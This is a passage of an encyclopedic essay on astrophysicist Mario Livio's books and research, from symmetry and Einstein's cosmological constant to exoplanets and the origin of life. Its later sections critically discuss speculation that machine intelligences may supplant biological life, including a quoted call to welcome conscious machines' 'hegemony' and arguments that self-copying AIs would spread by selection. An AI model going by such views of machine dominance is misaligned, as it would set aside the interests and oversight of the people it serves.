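In *The Equation That Couldn't Be Solved* (2005), Livio told how mathematicians came to understand symmetry through algebra. Formulas that use only arithmetic and roots can solve every equation up to the fourth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula solves all equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois explained why by studying how an equation's solutions can change places. His work led to group theory, which physicists now use to classify subatomic particles. Livio also applied symmetry to Bach's music and the choice of mates. The Economist praised his passion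 for symmetry in perception and the arts, but these applications are much looser than those in physics. For example, psychologists who study whether people prefer symmetrical faces get little help from group theory.

*Is God a Mathematician?* (2009) is about why mathematics describes the physical world so well. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4%, yet it proved accurate to better than one part in a million. Knot theory is a stranger case. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted tubes in the ether, the substance then thought to fill space. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait started to classify knots, hoping to explain the chemical elements. Thomson's theory of atoms failed, but mathematicians kept looking for ways to tell whether two tangled loops are the same knot. In 1984 Vaughan Jones found a new formula for doing so, which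 physicists soon connected with quantum field theory. Biologists now use knot theory to work out how enzymes cut and rejoin loops of DNA, by comparing the knots before and after.

Knot theory began as physics, so it is an imperfect example of pure mathematics that later turned out to describe the world. But its origin in Kelvin's ideas about atoms does not explain why it also applies to DNA.

Livio answered that mathematics is partly invented and partly discovered. People invent concepts and then discover relations among them that they are not free to choose. Greek mathematicians defined the golden ratio and Chinese mathematicians did not, but anyone who defines it will find it in the pentagon. Publishers Weekly wrote that Livio "hedges his bets". Marc Kaufman of The Washington Post referred to his "inconclusive conclusion", though he didn't mind it.

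Some mathematicians think people discover even the concepts, rather than invent them. Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape generated by a very short rule, was there to be found, like Mount Everest. Livio could reply that people invented the rule and then discovered the shape. He would then need a reason to think that the rule, unlike the shape, did not exist until someone wrote it down.

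The book inspired *The Great Math Mystery*, a film in the American television series NOVA that received an Emmy nomination in 2016.

### Einstein's "biggest blunder"

In *Brilliant Blunders* (2013), Livio argued that great scientists make serious mistakes and that science often advances because of those mistakes. Charles Darwin accepted the prevailing view that offspring blend their parents' traits, which would dilute a useful new trait before natural selection could spread it. Kelvin calculated that the Earth was at most a few hundred million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Linus Pauling, hurrying to beat his rivals, published a model of DNA with three strands instead of two. Fred Hoyle, who coined the term "Big Bang", rejected the theory. Einstein's mistake concerned the cosmological constant.

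Carl Zimmer wrote in The New York Times Book Review that the book was a valuable antidote to the idea that great scientists are above error. The Washington Post named it one of its notable books of 2013. Historians have paid most attention to what Livio wrote about Einstein.

In 1917 Einstein assumed that the universe as a whole was neither growing nor shrinking. His equations did not allow this for a universe containing matter, so he added a term that acts as a repulsion, the cosmological constant λ. It balanced gravity if

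λ = κρ/2 = 1/R²

where ρ is the average density of matter, R is the radius of the universe and κ is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. The balance was unstable, as Arthur Eddington showed in 1930, and Edwin Hubble's observations suggested that the universe was expanding anyway. Einstein dropped the constant in 1931. In 1956 the physicist George Gamow reported that Einstein had once called it the biggest blunder of his life. The story became famous, and the description of *The Accelerating Universe* on Livio's website repeats a version of it.

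When Livio looked for the source of the phrase, he found no record of it in Einstein's writings, and every account led back to Gamow. Gamow was known for practical jokes and seemed to have exaggerated how well he knew Einstein. He wrote that he had visited Einstein every two weeks during the Second World War on behalf of the US Navy. But Livio found a little-known 1986 article by Stephen Brunauer, who had recruited both men as consultants. Brunauer called Gamow's story false and wrote that he himself had visited Einstein most often, about once every two months.

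According to Weinstein (2013), in *George Gamow and Albert Einstein*, Livio also noted that the letters between Gamow and Einstein were rather formal. He asked why Einstein would have used such strong language to Gamow and not to his closest friends. Pauling's diary gave him another reason for doubt. In 1954 Einstein told Pauling that he had made "one great mistake", meaning his letter recommending that President Roosevelt build atomic bombs. Livio concluded that Einstein probably never used the famous phrase.

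Other scholars soon defended Gamow, at least in part. Galina Weinstein pointed out that Einstein did use strong language about his own errors. In 1922 he wrote to the physicist Max Born that he had committed "a monumental blunder" over an experiment. Weinstein suggested that he said something similar about the constant and that Gamow embellished it.

Cormac O'Raifeartaigh and Simon Mitton went further in *Interrogating the legend of Einstein's "biggest blunder"* (2018) and found it very likely that Einstein had used the phrase. Robert Finkelstein, the Navy's link with Einstein before Gamow, had met Einstein every week, so regular visits by Gamow are plausible. In 1947 Einstein told the cosmologist Georges Lemaître that he had always had a "bad conscience" about the constant. A year later he wrote Gamow an approving letter about the origin of the elements, at a time when he discussed cosmology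 with hardly anyone else. O'Raifeartaigh and Mitton set aside the remark to Pauling because it concerned a political mistake, not a scientific one.

They also found two more witnesses. The physicist John Wheeler wrote that he heard Einstein say to Gamow, in a doorway in Princeton, "That was my biggest blunder of my life". Ralph Alpher, Gamow's former student, recalled in 1998 that Einstein had called the constant a blunder. Both men gave their accounts decades after Gamow had made the story famous, which may have influenced their memories, and Alpher did not use the word "biggest". But Wheeler claimed to have heard the words himself. Livio was right that nobody had found the phrase in Einstein's papers, though scholars had not fully searched the late ones. His conclusion that Einstein probably never said it now looks too strong. However, Zakharov (2025), in *Nearly forgotten results in development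 of physical cosmology*, still finds it strange that Einstein would have confided in Gamow.

### Lemaître's missing paragraphs

Livio had a clearer success with an earlier historical puzzle. In 1927 Lemaître derived from Einstein's equations that galaxies should recede at speeds proportional to their distances. He used existing observations to estimate the rate of expansion at 625 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and published the result in French in a little-read Belgian journal. In 1929 Hubble published better evidence for the same relation, with a rate of 500, and received most of the credit. Both figures are several times too high. When the Royal Astronomical Society published an English translation of Lemaître's paper in 1931, the paragraph with his estimate was missing.

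In 2011 the astronomer Sidney van den Bergh was convinced that someone had cut the text to protect Hubble's claim, according to Scientific American's *Amateur Historian Claims Edwin Hubble Censored Rival's Work*. The mathematician David Block suggested that Hubble himself might have been involved. Livio went through the society's council minutes and all its surviving correspondence from 1931.

That November, Livio showed in *Mystery of the missing text solved* (*Nature*, 2011) that Lemaître had made the translation and the cuts himself. Lemaître explained in a letter of 9 March 1931 that he had left out the "provisional discussion of radial velocities which is clearly of no actual interest". By "actual" he probably meant "current", as in French, since Hubble's results had overtaken his. He also enclosed a copy of the French text with the omissions marked.

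Mitton (2020), in *Georges Lemaître and the foundations of Big Bang cosmology*, nevertheless blames William Smart, the society's secretary. Mitton says Smart asked for a translation of paragraphs 1 to 72 only, so Lemaître left out paragraph 73, which contained the rate of expansion. Block had read Smart's letter the same way, but Livio read the handwriting as "§§1–n", with n standing for the end of the paper.

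The rest of Smart's sentence supports Livio. Smart invited Lemaître to add new material and proposed a note to show readers which paragraphs came from the old paper. He did not ask Lemaître to remove anything, and Lemaître gave his own reasons for the cuts. Luminet (2013) also describes the translation as an updated version in an editorial note for a reprint of the 1927 paper.

The letter cleared Hubble of censorship but did not give him priority. Livio credited Lemaître with discovering the expansion and, tentatively, the law that describes it. He credited Hubble and his assistant Milton Humason with confirming the law in detail. According to Mitton, by 1950 Lemaître wanted to correct the history himself. In 2018 the International Astronomical Union recommended calling the law the Hubble–Lemaître law.

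### Kinds of curiosity

For *Why? What Makes Us Curious* (2017), Livio interviewed scientists who study curiosity and examined two very curious people, Leonardo and the physicist Richard Feynman. He argued that there are several kinds of curiosity, with different causes. In Science Friday's *Probing Humanity's Endless 'Why?'* (2017), he described perceptual curiosity as the unease people feel when something surprises or puzzles them, "a bit like an itch you need to scratch". Epistemic curiosity is the love of knowledge, which is usually pleasant. Specific curiosity is the wish for one piece of information, such as the name of a book's author. He told Knowledge at Wharton about a fourth kind, diversive curiosity, which people show when they constantly check their phones to ward off boredom. He thought the appetite for novelty declines with age but the love of knowledge does not.

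These kinds can overlap. A trivia question, for instance, arouses curiosity that is both specific and epistemic. Livio relied on an experiment with trivia questions that Min Jeong Kang and colleagues published in 2009. Nineteen students read 40 questions in a brain scanner. For each, they silently guessed the answer, rated their curiosity and confidence, and then saw the correct answer. One question asked which instrument was invented to sound like a human voice (the violin). Students were most curious when they were moderately sure of their guess. When curiosity was high, the scans showed more activity in the left caudate and parts of the prefrontal cortex, regions that also respond when people expect a reward. In Nautilus' *Why curiosity can be both painful and pleasurable*, Livio compared the feeling to waiting for the curtain to go up on a play.

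For perceptual curiosity, Livio drew on work by Marieke Jepma and colleagues. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes how they showed people blurred pictures of familiar objects, followed by clear ones. Livio reported that this kind of curiosity activates brain regions involved in conflict, hunger and thirst. He thought the contrast with Kang's result supported his distinction between unpleasant and pleasant curiosity.

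The evidence for that distinction is limited. The two experiments tested different kinds of curiosity with different tasks, so the tasks might explain some of the contrast. The left caudate is also active when people give to charity or punish unfairness, so its activity alone cannot show what someone is feeling. Livio admitted on Science Friday that scans reveal "very little". In *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) warned that researchers had no widely agreed definition of curiosity and few standard ways to study it. After a later study scanned 32 people, its corresponding author, Jacqueline Gottlieb, still called the mechanisms "very poorly understood", according to PsyPost's *Brain imaging reveals the neural roots of curiosity*.

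### Galileo and climate denial

In the Wharton interview Livio also said that curiosity almost disappeared in the Middle Ages, mostly because of the church. Few historians of science would accept this, since medieval universities taught natural philosophy with the church's support. He examined a later and better documented conflict in *Galileo and the Science Deniers* (2020), a finalist for the Phi Beta Kappa Award in Science.

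Galileo's observations and experiments contradicted conventional wisdom and the church's teaching. The church put him on trial in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, and banned his book. Livio compared Galileo's opponents with people who now dismiss the evidence for climate change. He also admired Galileo for writing in Italian instead of Latin so that more people could read him, and argued that science belongs to general culture as much as literature does.

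Publishers Weekly found the parallel illuminating, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben endorsed the book. Stephen Barr, reviewing it in The Washington Post, praised Livio's grasp of the history and theology. But he described the affair as a mixture of academic rivalries, clashing personalities and religious politics, which is harder to compare with modern science denial. The leading Galileo scholars Michele Camerota and Maurice Finocchiaro also endorsed the book. In their comments on Livio's website, they praise his portrait of Galileo and his case for uniting the sciences and humanities, but do not mention climate.

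The parallel is flawed mainly because Galileo's critics had some good scientific arguments. If the Earth moved, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Galileo's favourite proof, based on the tides, was wrong. Astronomers of the time were divided, whereas climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. Someone who rejects their conclusion can even claim to be the new Galileo. The comparison works better for the church authorities, who used scripture and censorship to settle a question about nature.

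Livio also investigated the legend that Galileo muttered "And yet it moves" after his trial. The story first appeared in print in 1757, more than a century after Galileo's death. A painting that came to light in 1911 bore the words and apparently dated from the 1640s, so the phrase seemed to be much older. Livio traced the painting's later history and concluded that it was probably from the nineteenth century. Without it, there is no good evidence that anyone attributed the words to Galileo in his own time.

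## Life elsewhere, thinking machines and his present work

According to Closer To Truth, Livio concentrated from about 2010 on planets around other stars and on the conditions for life. Astronomers had begun to find many such planets, some in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a rocky planet could have liquid water on its surface. Livio wanted to know whether the solar system is unusual in any way that matters for life. The answer bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilizations although the galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it.

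### Is intelligence bound to be rare?

He had worked on the paradox before. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life must be extremely rare. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all, and life on Earth needed about 4 billion to produce complex creatures on land. Carter saw no connection between the time evolution takes and the lifetime of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two were typically similar. If evolution were usually much faster, intelligence should have appeared early in the Sun's life. Carter concluded that it is usually much slower, and that most stars die before intelligence appears around them. Earth would be a rare exception, and in such exceptions intelligence should arrive late, as it did here.

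Livio answered that the two times might be connected after all, and he set out the argument again in a book chapter, Livio (2018), in *How Special Is the Solar System?*. Ultraviolet light kills cells, so life on land may have to wait for a layer of ozone. Ozone requires oxygen, and on a young planet the star's own ultraviolet light releases the first oxygen by splitting water vapour. Smaller stars live longer but give off less of this light, so the oxygen builds up more slowly. For stars like the Sun or somewhat smaller, Livio and Kopelman estimated

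τ_life / τ_star ≈ 0.4 (τ_star / τ_Sun)^1.7

where τ_life is the time until life appears on land and τ_star is the lifetime of the star. For the Sun this gives 4 billion years out of 10. For a star that lasts 15 billion years it gives about 12 billion, and for one that lasts more than about 17 billion, life on land would come too late. Long-lived stars are the more numerous ones, so most civilizations should arise near this cut-off, where the two times are similar. Carter's coincidence would then need no special explanation.

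Livio called this a toy model and claimed only that Carter could be wrong. Living things produced most of the Earth's oxygen, so biology may have determined how quickly it built up more than starlight did. Even if the model is right, it removes an argument that intelligence is rare but doesn't show that it is common.

### Asteroids and a well-placed giant

Livio's main partner in this research has been the astrophysicist Rebecca Martin. In *On the formation and evolution of asteroid belts*, Martin and Livio (2012) considered what life might need besides a planet in the habitable zone. Asteroids may have brought the Earth its water and much of the metal in its crust. A collision may have formed the Moon, which steadies the Earth's axis, and the impact that killed the dinosaurs may have made room for mammals.

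Martin and Livio proposed that asteroid belts form near the snow line, the distance from a young star beyond which water freezes. In the solar system it lay at about 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Ice adds to the solid material beyond the line, so giant planets form there. A giant planet's gravity stirs up the rocks just inside its orbit, so they smash one another to pieces instead of merging into a planet. The two checked the idea against warm dust around 20 stars, which probably comes from colliding asteroids, and found that the dust lay at about the distances they had calculated.

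A giant planet that later drifts towards its star will scatter the asteroid belt. Of 520 known giant planets, only 19 were outside the snow line, so fewer than 4% of the systems could have had a compact belt like the Sun's. A giant that never moved might be no better for life. The Sun's original belt had about as much mass as the Earth, and the asteroid bombardment would have been devastating if Jupiter had not cleared out 99.9% of that mass while shifting slightly inward. Martin and Livio suggested that complex life might therefore be rare.

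They warned that the 4% could be misleading, because planets close to their stars are the easiest to find. Later surveys showed that it was, since giant planets are most common near the snow line, and Martin and Livio (2022) accepted in *Asteroids and life* that Jupiter's position is not particularly special. Having a giant planet at all is less usual, as surveys put the frequency of planets with at least a tenth of Jupiter's mass at about 26%.

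The 2022 paper also dealt with how asteroids reach the Earth. An asteroid's oval orbit slowly swings around the Sun, and at one distance within the belt the rate of this swing matches a frequency set mainly by Saturn. In this resonance, repeated tugs stretch the orbit until it crosses the Earth's. Martin and Livio simulated 10,000 asteroids, enlarging the Earth to ten times its radius to produce enough collisions to count. With Jupiter and Saturn in their present places, 126 asteroids hit the Earth, compared with only 14 when Saturn was removed. Of 13 other systems with two suitable giant planets, four had this resonance where a belt would be. From this small and biased sample, they concluded that the fine-tuning life might require is "not excessive".

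Livio had reached a similar view in his 2018 chapter. He found two oddities in the solar system. It has no super-Earths (planets of up to ten Earth masses, which orbit more than half of nearby Sun-like stars) and nothing inside Mercury's orbit. He could not show that either matters for life. He also warned against multiplying the probabilities of every feature of the solar system, because that would make any system look unique.

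### Planets of red dwarfs

Many of the known planets in habitable zones orbit red dwarfs, stars with less than about 0.6 times the Sun's mass. Red dwarfs are common and live very long, but their flares can strip a planet of its air. Childs, Martin and Livio (2022) described another obstacle to life in *Life on Exoplanets In the Habitable Zone of M-Dwarfs?*. They examined 48 systems with a small planet in the habitable zone, mostly around red dwarfs but some around larger stars. Twenty-seven of the systems had more than one known planet, and none had a giant planet. Without a giant, a system probably has no stable asteroid belt and nothing to send asteroids inward, so these planets are probably lifeless if life needs asteroid impacts.

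The missing giants could be there but undetected. Childs and colleagues thought this unlikely for red dwarfs, where the snow line is so close to the star that astronomers should be able to detect a giant near it by the way it pulls the star back and forth. The reasoning is weaker for the Sun-like stars in the sample, because Jupiter takes twelve years to go around the Sun and astronomers could easily miss a similar planet around another star. Five other red dwarfs were known to have giants beyond the snow line. Astronomers had found no small planets closer to those stars, but they discovered three of the five systems by a method that cannot detect small planets there.

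The main weakness is the premise that life needs asteroid impacts. Chemistry gives it some support. When a large asteroid with an iron core hits an ocean, the iron takes oxygen from the water and releases hydrogen, which makes the air more favourable to simple organic molecules. But nobody has shown that life could not begin without this, and Martin and Livio presented the premise as an assumption whose consequences they wanted to explore. Childs and colleagues pointed out that clear signs of life on a red dwarf's planet would count against it. An asteroid belt might also form without a giant planet, if rocks scattered from elsewhere settle there.

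### How life began

Livio wrote his eighth popular book, *Is Earth Exceptional?* (2024), with Jack Szostak, a chemist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The book combines laboratory research on the origin of life with the astronomical search for life elsewhere. Publishers Weekly called it "probing if dense".

Cells use DNA and RNA to store the instructions for making proteins, but they also need proteins to make DNA and RNA. This circularity long made it hard to explain how life began. In *A Nobel-Prize Winner and Astrophysicist on the Origins of Life*, Livio and Szostak explain that biochemists solved the problem by discovering that RNA can speed up chemical reactions, as proteins do. Early life could therefore have used RNA both to store instructions and to speed up reactions. The origin of life might then come down to the origin of an RNA molecule that copies itself.

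They think this happened in ponds or small lakes. In *Was Life on Earth Inevitable or Incredible?*, published in Scientific American, they reject the popular idea of a "primordial soup". When Stanley Miller and Harold Urey sent sparks through a mixture of gases in 1952, they got tiny amounts of thousands of chemicals, but making RNA requires large amounts of just a few. An ocean would dilute those chemicals, but a pond that dries out, refills, freezes and thaws can concentrate them, and sunlight can supply the ultraviolet energy several of the reactions need.

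They reject hot springs on the sea floor for the same reasons, and add that no plausible reactions there are known to produce the building blocks of RNA, proteins or cell membranes. That claim is too sweeping, because in 2019 Laurie Barge and colleagues made alanine, a building block of proteins, from a simpler organic compound under conditions meant to resemble such a spring. Barge's team did not make RNA, but researchers still disagree about where life began, and Szostak's work is on the RNA side of the dispute.

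Livio and Szostak don't answer the question in the book's title. Nobody knows the chance of life starting on any one planet, so they call it premature to conclude, as many people do, that life must exist elsewhere because the Milky Way may have a billion Earth-sized planets in habitable zones. If the chance were one in a million, about a thousand of those billion planets would have life, but if it were one in a trillion, the Earth would almost certainly be alone.

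They illustrate the difficulty with ferrocyanides, compounds of iron and cyanide that are important in laboratory routes to RNA. Deposits could have formed readily on the early Earth, but water could have washed them away before the next step, and other ingredients had to arrive in the right order. The two expect chemists to work out how life might have begun, though not exactly how it did. Finding a possible pathway would show that life could arise from chemistry but not how often it does, so they conclude that astronomers have to search.

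### Two quests

In 2015 the literary agent John Brockman asked about 200 contributors to his website, Edge, "What do you think about machines that think?" Livio began with humans, the thinking machines that nature has already made, and asked whether such machines exist on other planets. He reprinted his answer in HuffPost's *Intelligent Machines*, with a preface on Stephen Hawking's warnings that advanced aliens might destroy humanity and that full artificial intelligence (AI) could end it.

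Livio did not try to refute Hawking. He thought people could hardly choose to abandon either quest, because human curiosity, soon to be the subject of his book *Why?*, is "an unstoppable drive". This overlooks how much the search for aliens depends on money. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled NASA's search for radio signals a year after it began, although private donors kept part of it going. Livio himself noted that usually only large space agencies can pay for the search for life, which offers no quick profit. AI offers enormous profits, so he thought it might have the advantage.

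He also predicted that astronomers could find some form of life beyond the solar system within about 30 years if life is not extremely uncommon. If it is everywhere, they could with luck find it within ten, using the TESS satellite and the James Webb Space Telescope. The ten years ended in 2025 without a confirmed discovery. That year, astronomers using Webb reported a possible sign of life on the planet K2-18b, a gas that living things produce on Earth, but other groups found the evidence too weak. In an interview with the astronomer Leslie Looney, reported by the University of Illinois (2026), Livio still considered whether humans are alone one of his great open questions.

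Both instruments were late, Webb by more than three years. Livio had attached a large "if" to the shorter forecast, and the failure of that forecast is mild evidence against life being everywhere. The longer forecast runs until about 2045.

AI has moved much faster, and Livio's guess about the advantage of profit has held up well. By late 2026, AI systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

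He nevertheless thought that finding intelligent aliens, or showing that they are exceedingly rare, would matter more philosophically and "rival the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions combined". He reasoned that intelligence is humanity's last claim to be special. A machine that matched human intelligence would also threaten that claim, but he did not discuss this.

### Aliens as machines

Livio returned to the subject in 2023 in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, a Scientific American article written with Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, that human brains may already be near the limit, and that computers do not share these constraints. Computers have other limits, such as heat and the speed of light, but the argument works as long as those are much higher.

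Machines will therefore overtake humans, perhaps within one or two centuries, and may then keep developing for billions of years. Human technological civilization has lasted a few thousand years at most. If life elsewhere follows a similar course, its organic technological phase is also brief. Suppose that phase lasts 10,000 years and the machines that follow last a billion. Someone who found such a civilization at a random time would have about one chance in 100,000 of finding it still organic. Rees and Livio conclude that any aliens humans detect will probably be post-biological, meaning electronic intelligences descended from biological beings, and that they may live in deep space, since they need neither air nor water.

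The conclusion depends on the machines surviving. The astronomer Michael Garrett has argued that AI may destroy most civilizations within 100 to 200 years, before they settle other planets. In passages quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), he adds that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and that the lack of any trace of them suggests they are very rare or do not exist.

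Rees and Livio also ask whether the machines would be conscious, and they think the answer decides how people should feel about such a future. If the machines have no inner life, the future looks bleak. If they are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". It is hard to see why anyone should be sure of this. Conscious machines could suffer or treat humans cruelly, and Rees and Livio end the essay by saying that humans will not be able to fathom the motives of such beings.

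### Would the machines stay at home?

If machine civilizations can last for billions of years, they have had plenty of time to reach Earth, which seems to make the Fermi paradox harder to resolve. Rees and Livio reply that people expect aliens to be aggressive and expansionist because natural selection shaped life on Earth. The evolution of machines "will not involve natural selection", they write, so machines need not expand and might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

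Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury had already suggested in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that drives such as territoriality lose their relevance once life is no longer biological. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Ćirković argued at length against the assumption that advanced civilizations expand.

Even if machines need not expand, some still might. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that an explanation based on the behaviour of aliens has to hold for every civilization throughout its history. Jason Wright and colleagues called the failure to account for this the "monocultural fallacy" in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). They cite estimates that a single civilization could settle the galaxy in one million to 100 million years, although a population that did not grow might take 10 billion.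 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord made a similar point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), noting that the paradox would remain if only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves. If each of 1,000 civilizations independently had a 99% chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

The claim about natural selection is also doubtful. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection acts on anything that varies, retains its traits and differs in how well it spreads. AI systems can meet all three conditions, and millions of their generations could pass within a human lifetime. Hendrycks was writing about competition between companies and armies, but the same reasoning applies in space. If some machines copy themselves to other stars and others do not, after a few million years most machines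 will descend from the ones that did, even if nobody designed them to be aggressive. The physicist Mather (2015) answered the same Edge question as Livio in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, writing that thinking machines are already evolving by competition and reproduction, as Darwin described for living things.

Machines might escape selection if they checked every copy for errors, or if one intelligence kept control of all the others. Rees and Livio do not argue for either possibility. A better defence of their reply is that expansion may stop, or may be hard to see. Gros shows in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* that the galaxy could contain a stable population of expanding civilizations if they sometimes lose interest in expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that a machine civilization could do most of its computing in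 one compact place and still visit nearby stars with small probes that take few resources to build and that humans might not notice.

Machines that hardly reveal themselves would create a different problem for the essay, because the few civilizations that are still organic and noisy could then make up a larger share of those humans detect. Rees and Livio suggest looking for huge structures that collect a star's light and for artefacts in the solar system, but contemplative machines might build neither. There may also be no paradox to explain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life and intelligence, humans could well be alone in the galaxy. This finding fits the caution of Livio's book with Szostak better than the essay with Rees.

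Much of the 2023 essay came from Rees. He had already covered the limits of the brain, the one or two centuries and the brief organic phase, partly in the same sentences, in his solo Nautilus article *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015). In a later article, *SETI*, he granted that aliens could be expansionist and that most people who had thought about it seemed to expect this. The 2023 essay's statements about consciousness and natural selection are joint. The remarks on curiosity, profit and the two revolutions are Livio's alone, as is the forecast. Neither text proposes any policy on AI. Rees touched on the subject in his own answer to Edge, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), writing that many people think the field needs guidelines for responsible innovation.

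### Since leaving the institute

Livio is an astrophysicist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Martin also works, and a visiting professor at the Weizmann Institute, where he took his master's degree. In 2017 he wrote in *Nature* about an unpublished 1939 essay by Winston Churchill on alien life, which had come to light in 2016. Churchill reasoned about which planets could support life much as astronomers do now. Livio later wrote about a second unpublished piece by Churchill, on evolution. His newest article in *Scientific American* is the one he wrote with Szostak on the origin of life.

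He talked about their book on Science Friday's *How The Origin Of Life On Earth Can Help Find Life* (2024), and the podcast New Books in the History of Science released an episode about it in August 2025. The science and music festival Starmus lists him as a speaker at its events on La Palma and at the Kennedy Center in Washington.

According to Livio's website, he is science advisor to the Baltimore Symphony Orchestra and has presented scientific topics at several of its concerts. He also worked with the composer Paola Prestini on the *Hubble Cantata*, a piece inspired by the telescope's images and discoveries.
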